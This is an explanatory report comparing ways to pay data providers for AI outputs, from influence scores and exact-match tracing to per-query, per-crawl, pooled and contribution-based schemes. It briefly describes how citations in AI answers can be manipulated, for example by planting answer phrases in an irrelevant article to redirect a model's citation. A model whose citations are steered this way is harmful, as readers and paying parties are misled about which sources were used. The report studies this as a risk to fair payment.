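influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. ∇L lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and H describes how the training loss curves around the model's current parameters. The score is high when changes that help the model predict the passage would also help it predict the answer. For each answer, the method scores every training passage it examines.

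Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) tested whether the highest influence scores go to the right passages. They trained small models on text containing facts such as the capital of Poland. They removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of each fact, along with some that mentioned only one, and trained the models again. For facts that the retrained models no longer knew, they examined the ten sentences with the highest influence scores. At most 35% of these mentioned both parts of the fact.

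With one version of the method, 66% of the top-scoring sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one part of the fact. A fragment such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." could score highly for a fact about Argentina. Such sentences may well have helped the model, but their publishers would not expect to be paid for them. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence scores could lead to unfair compensation.

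In the retraining experiment, the model trained on all of Wikipedia got about 660 of the tested facts right, and the model trained on the reduced text got only 261 of those wrong. Some relevant sentences probably escaped the filter, but the second model may also have inferred some of the other facts from indirect evidence. For those facts, no single sentence is the obvious one to pay for.

### How well the scores predict retraining

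Researchers usually check influence estimates by training many models on random portions of the data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 models, each trained on half of a dataset, and checks whether the estimates correctly rank the models by how well they predict a given text. A good score shows that the estimates work for large groups of passages, but it is weaker evidence that they work for the single article a publisher wants payment for.

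*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) interprets an ordinary influence score in a large neural network as the model's response to giving a training sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of how the model would change if it were retrained without that sentence. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, found that no method was best on every task and that simple alternatives were sometimes good enough.

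*MAGIC* (2025) predicts almost exactly what effect changing the training data would have, by working backwards through the entire training process to calculate how each passage affected one prediction. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that this takes a lot of computation when many answers need separate study, and proposes estimates that take less. An analytics company with thousands of questions a day would have this problem, and it would also need the model supplier to run the calculation.

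Even a perfect prediction would give only leave-one-out credit, which is based on what changes when a single source is removed. If a thousand articles say that rain hurts garden sales, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each publisher would get zero. Shapley values would divide the credit among the publishers, but calculating them exactly would require retraining the model on an impossibly large number of combinations of articles.

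Dividing a payment also requires knowing how much each source contributed, which some faster methods discard. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports only the order of the most influential images, so the first could have slightly more influence than the second or a hundred times more.

### Matching the answer's exact words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach. It finds long stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the trillions of tokens of training text, and shows the documents that contain them. An index of the training text makes the search fast, and a keyword-based score ranks the documents.

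A match proves that the words were in the training data, and a publisher can check this by reading the document. The model may still have produced the words without drawing on that document, since a common phrase may appear in thousands of others or come from the model's general knowledge of English.

The method also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share. OLMoTrace did better than the paper's own method on passages of 7 tokens, but considerably worse on passages longer than 15. A supplier that paid for exact matches could therefore lower its bill by training its model to paraphrase.

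Neither influence scores nor exact matches can yet support fair payment for each query. The scores are too uncertain and take too much computation, and the matches cover only copied wording. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which studies image models, cautions that attribution scores alone do not establish a right to compensation.

Two recent proposals combine such scores with a fixed fee. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a licence fee for all training data, plus a small payment whenever the model's output closely resembles a rare creative element in someone's work. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) derives a formula for combining a fixed fee with royalties in a market for AI-generated music, and calculates what inaccurate attribution would cost that market. It attributes output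 to each creator's whole catalogue rather than to single songs, so there are far fewer parties to distinguish.

Fixed fees suit most of the training text behind an analytics product. The model learned about rain and gardens from articles that contributed a little to many answers, and nobody can say how much they contributed to this one. But A, B and C supplied data for a specific question, and the retailer can test what the answer would have been without them.

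### Paying by the model's own citations

Payment could be based on citations, which are already in the audit trail and simple to count. However, B would then receive nothing for figures identical to A's, and Patel and colleagues describe citations in AI search as highly unreliable and easy to manipulate.

Payment would give providers a reason to manipulate citations. Khan and Bhuyan moved a model's citation to an irrelevant article by adding four words of the answer to that article. A data provider that earned money from each citation could fill its documents with phrases likely to appear in answers. The analytics company would also be tempted to instruct the model to prefer citing sources that charge less. Either change could leave the answer the same, so the director would have no reason to notice.

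The news scheme from Mobius and colleagues reduces part of this problem. The model cites a numbered fact instead of a publisher, and a separate index lists everyone who carried that fact, so choosing A's copy over B's would not change their payments. But the scheme depends on the model to list the facts it used. If the model cited the wet weeks while relying on the analysts' old instruction, C would be paid for records that had no effect on the conclusion. The retailer could find such cases by rerunning a random sample of answers with the cited facts removed or altered.

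## What existing payment schemes for data count and pay

Most companies that pay for data pay for events that are easy to count, such as a query on a table or a visit from a crawler (a program that fetches web pages). They rarely rerun a product to find out what each source contributed. The choice of event determines who can check the bill and how a buyer or seller could cheat.

| Event that triggers payment | What the meter records | Who can check it | How someone could game it |
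|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to use the data | A licence and its dates | Both parties | The buyer uses the data outside the licence |
| A crawl | Each page fetched | Both parties, in their own logs | The buyer keeps a copy, or the seller spreads an article over several pages |
| A query on a dataset | Each query that reads paid data | The customer and the marketplace | The buyer copies the table with one query |
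| Retrieval | Each time an item appears in search results | Mainly the company running the search | The seller adds likely search terms |
| A citation | Each source credited in an answer | Readers for single answers, but only the AI company for the total | The seller writes text that models tend to cite |
| Estimated contribution | A score from the AI company's formula | Usually only the AI company | The AI company changes the formula |

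Events further down the table generally reflect the data's value to a buyer more closely. They are also harder for a provider to verify, because they happen inside the buyer's systems.

### Per-query prices on Snowflake Marketplace

On Snowflake Marketplace, data providers sell access to tables that customers query from their own accounts. According to Snowflake's *Paid listings pricing models*, a provider can charge a fixed price per query, a fee for each month the customer uses the data, or both. It can instead charge a flat upfront fee for a term of 1 to 36 months.

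In one of Snowflake's examples, a customer gets 1,000 free queries a month and then pays $0.01 per query, up to a maximum of $200 a month. A customer that runs 3,000 queries pays $20, and one that runs 21,000 or more pays $200. Every plan with a per-query price must include such a maximum.

Suppose provider C sold its rainfall records on these terms, and the retailer's product ran four queries on them for each of 300 questions a day. The product would run 36,000 queries in a 30-day month, which would cost $350 without the maximum. C would receive at most $200, or about 2 cents per question, and would earn nothing more if the number of questions doubled.

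Snowflake says a query can incur a charge even if it returns no rows. B would therefore earn money when the product fetched its spending figures, even though the answer never used them. C's income would also depend on how the model writes SQL, because five small queries cost five times as much as one larger query that returns the same data. A new model could change the bill even if people asked the same questions.

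The retailer can easily check the count by comparing Snowflake's daily usage records with its own query history. However, if the retailer copies paid data into a new table, Snowflake charges for the query that creates the table but not for later queries of it. The retailer could then use the copy for free, unless the provider's terms forbid it.

Publishers also sell access to their articles through Snowflake. In June 2026, Digiday's *Perplexity’s new ‘trust and transparency’ pitch does little to win over publishers* reported that some had made six-figure deals letting companies' internal AI tools query their paywalled articles. An analytics product that draws on a trade magazine would need a similar licence.

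### Cloudflare's move from crawls to use

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for more than 20% of the web, launched Pay Per Crawl in July 2025. A site owner sets a price of at least $0.001 per page, which an AI company's crawler must pay to get the page. According to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl FAQ*, the owner can't charge one crawler more than another. Repeat visits cost the same as first visits, and failed requests are free. Cloudflare tells crawler operators that each successful response includes the exact charge.

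*Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a guide from the advertising software organisation Prebid. In November, Cloudflare's scheme was still in closed beta and had no public payout figures. Cloudflare had not named the crawlers that pay or published its own cut. At the minimum price of $0.001 a fetch, a million fetches would bring in $1,000 before that cut.

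A publisher can match every charge to a request in its own logs. But a crawler that keeps a copy of a page pays once, however many answers later draw on it. Matthew Conroy of Cloudflare makes the same criticism in *Making AI search smarter*, calling crawling "a crude measure of value". Cloudflare's data suggest that over half of the crawling by legitimate bots fetches pages that haven't changed, and Pay Per Crawl would reward those wasted visits.

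Many AI companies can also get web content without paying its publisher. The publisher People Inc. went from blocking about 2,100 kinds of bot to more than 30,000, and still misses some. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) cites an estimate that data brokers earn $1 billion reselling scraped content, with very little of the money reaching the newsrooms that produced the content.

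In July 2026, Cloudflare began testing alternative payment arrangements that it calls Pay Per Use. In one, Ceramic.ai, a search company, pays publishers when their content appears in its search results. In another, You.com lets an AI agent buy a single piece of premium content when it needs it. Neither arrangement had a public price at launch, according to PPC Land, which describes the new approach as payment for content that ends up in an answer. Ceramic.ai's condition for payment is looser, because content can appear in search results without being used in the answer.

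Cloudflare also opened a waiting list for a gateway that lets sellers charge for datasets and APIs as well as web pages. C could use it to charge for each request for its rainfall records. Cloudflare plans to settle the charges in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. Settling a charge this way doesn't measure how much C's records contributed to an answer.

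### Pools divided among publishers

The AI search company Perplexity pays publishers from a pool. According to Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025), participating publishers get 80% of the subscription revenue from its Comet Plus product, and Perplexity initially set aside $42.5 million. Comet Plus costs $5 a month, and Charlotte Tobitt of Press Gazette reports that seven US-based and French publishers joined as launch partners. At that price and revenue share, about 885,000 people would need to subscribe for a year to generate $42.5 million for publishers.

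Digiday's *How Perplexity's new revenue model works* describes three events that earn a publisher a share of revenue: a visit to its site through Perplexity's Comet browser, a citation in an answer, and the use of an article by Comet's AI assistant to complete a task. Perplexity did not disclose how much weight each event carries, so a publisher could not calculate what it was owed from its own citation count. The size of the pool is also unclear, because Digiday describes it as including revenue from Perplexity's more expensive subscriptions, whereas Axios mentions only Comet Plus.

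Jessica Chan, who runs Perplexity's publisher partnerships, told Digiday that publishers could make "millions" from the new scheme. Perplexity had already sent payments under an earlier scheme that shared advertising revenue. Chan wouldn't give the total but said it was "not a humongous number yet". By June 2026, publishers still did not seem to be getting much money from Perplexity, according to Digiday. Perplexity had meanwhile begun signing separate licences with health and finance data providers for its AI agent.

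A newer pool covers many publishers under one licence. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that RSL, a licensing collective that is changing its name to the Internet Licensing Collective, signed its first customer in November. Yahoo pays a blanket fee to use members' content in its AI search engine, Scout, and publishers earn money according to how Scout uses their work. The fee is a percentage of the licensee's revenue that rises as revenue grows, which makes it cheaper for a new company to start.

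The collective declined to disclose Yahoo's fee. On the day of the announcement, Mather Economics used an economic model, not actual payments, to estimate that collective licensing could bring publishers 15–35% of AI companies' revenue.

Revenue pools give the buyer less reason to stop providers from cheating. If a publisher inflates its citations, Perplexity still pays out 80% of the revenue, and the other publishers receive less. On Snowflake, a provider that found a way to trigger extra queries would increase the customer's bill, so the customer would have a reason to investigate.

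### Payment for estimated contribution

Microsoft and Google are both testing payments based on what content adds to an answer. Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes the Publisher Content Marketplace, where publishers set licence terms and AI developers pay for "delivered value". Microsoft named seven US publishers that helped design it, including the Associated Press and Condé Nast, and said Yahoo was joining as a buyer. The marketplace gives publishers reports on how AI products use their content, but the announcement includes no prices or payouts.

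In Digiday's *Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its ‘click-to-sign’ publisher AI content marketplace*, Kolar says negotiations between publishers and AI companies could take months. So Microsoft is working on a standard contract that publishers can accept online, as 18,000 brands already do for its MSN news service. Microsoft is still testing how to set prices.

Google's scheme gives publishers less information. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes a pilot that pays publishers when Google judges that their content contributed "significantly" to an answer from Gemini or Google's AI search features. Google has approached at least dozens of publishers. Those that join see a monthly total but not how Google calculated it, and Google has not published how much it has paid overall. Critics quoted in the article suspect that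 the scheme is mainly a legal defence.

A publisher with a low total would not know whether its articles were unhelpful or merely similar to someone else's. Google also sets the price and does the counting, whereas on Snowflake the provider sets the price and the customer can check the count.

*Attestation across the AI Supply Chain* (Vincent, 2026) proposes a common format for verifiable records of who contributed what to a model or an output. A provider could use such records to challenge a payment. Vincent acknowledges that producing them would add costs.

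### The director's answer under three meters

The retailer could divide its 90p in three ways: equally among the outside sources the product read, equally among those it cited, or by contribution, using the Shapley values already calculated.

| Meter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay per source read | 30p | 30p | 30p |
| Pay per citation | 45p | 0p | 45p |
| Pay by contribution | 35p | 35p | 20p |

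Paying per source read rewards B for having the right figures available. It would also reward providers of irrelevant data. If the product had fetched petrol prices from a fourth provider and not used them, each of the four would have received 22.5p.

Paying per citation gives C more than twice its Shapley value and B nothing. This might partly even out over time. If the model used A's and B's figures equally often for similar questions, each would average 22.5p and C would still get 45p. But if the model always used whichever source came first in its list, B would never earn anything, even for questions its figures could have answered.

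Paying by contribution treats A and B alike, but it requires reruns. The product has already run one of the eight combinations of sources. If each of the other seven runs cost 5p, measuring the contributions would cost 35p, more than a third of the payment.

The retailer could instead measure one answer in fifty and use the average shares to set every provider's monthly payment. With 9,000 questions a month, that means testing 180 answers. A provider whose data mattered in 1% of answers would appear in about two of them, so its income could double or vanish from one month to the next by chance. Averaging over a year would reduce these swings.

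### Paying by use or by flat licence

Usage pricing suits buyers who don't yet know how much data they need. Snowflake tells providers that usage pricing attracts customers who would not commit to a long contract. For example, a retailer that queries weather data twice a year has little reason to buy a year's access. Providers can also earn more as use of their data grows. In Digiday's *WTF is pay per ‘demonstrated’ value in AI content licensing?*, Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive calls payment by value the most complicated model but "by far the best". He compares it to music royalties because publishers earn more when the AI company does.

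But payments per event can be tiny. OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years. At Cloudflare's minimum price, a publisher would need about 50 billion paid crawls a year to earn as much. Higher prices are more plausible for specialised data with few substitutes. For other content, EMARKETER's *Usage-based deals could reshape AI content monetization models* warns that AI companies might start a price war by favouring the cheapest sources.

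Paying by usage also favours data that people query often. C may spend as much each year on rain gauges in a remote valley as on those near a city, yet earn almost nothing from the valley's data until the valley floods. A regular fee, charged in addition to a price per query, can pay for keeping such data available. Snowflake's monthly fee would not do this, because it applies only in months when the customer runs a query. C would need to sell a flat-fee subscription or recover the cost from its more popular data.

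Detailed usage reports can expose customers' questions. Ceramic's, for example, show publishers the top queries that led to their content. If A received the director's question, it would learn that a retailer was losing sales in the north, and A might also sell data to that retailer's competitors. Monthly counts without the questions' text would reveal much less, but A would have to trust that they were accurate. An independent auditor could compare the counts with a sample of full trails under a confidentiality agreement, and a tamper-evident log would help the auditor detect deleted entries.

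Sellers also have an incentive to write in ways that raise the count they are paid on, and Khan and Bhuyan's results suggest that citations are easy to influence. Companies can already buy help with their visibility in AI answers, such as a $50-a-month product that HubSpot launched in April 2026. Numerical data offer less scope for this than articles do, because adding persuasive phrases to a rainfall table does not change its figures. But C could still write a table description that makes an agent more likely to query the table. Testing a sample of answers without C's data would show whether the extra queries had changed the answers.

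Flat licences avoid most of these problems because the buyer knows the cost in advance, the provider has a guaranteed income, and nobody has to count anything. They are also the established option. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023 and describe licensing as still largely bespoke. The main drawback of flat licences is the cost of negotiation, which tends to exclude small providers. Standard contracts like Microsoft's could reduce that cost.

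A flat fee still has to reflect what the data are worth, and usage records can help estimate that. Weiss and colleagues report that publishers have used records of AI companies' crawling when negotiating licences. With only three providers, the retailer would probably do best to pay each a flat annual fee, keep its query logs, and rerun a sample of answers without each source before renewing. Those tests would show that it needs either A or B but not both, and dropping one would save it more money than any better way of dividing the 90p.
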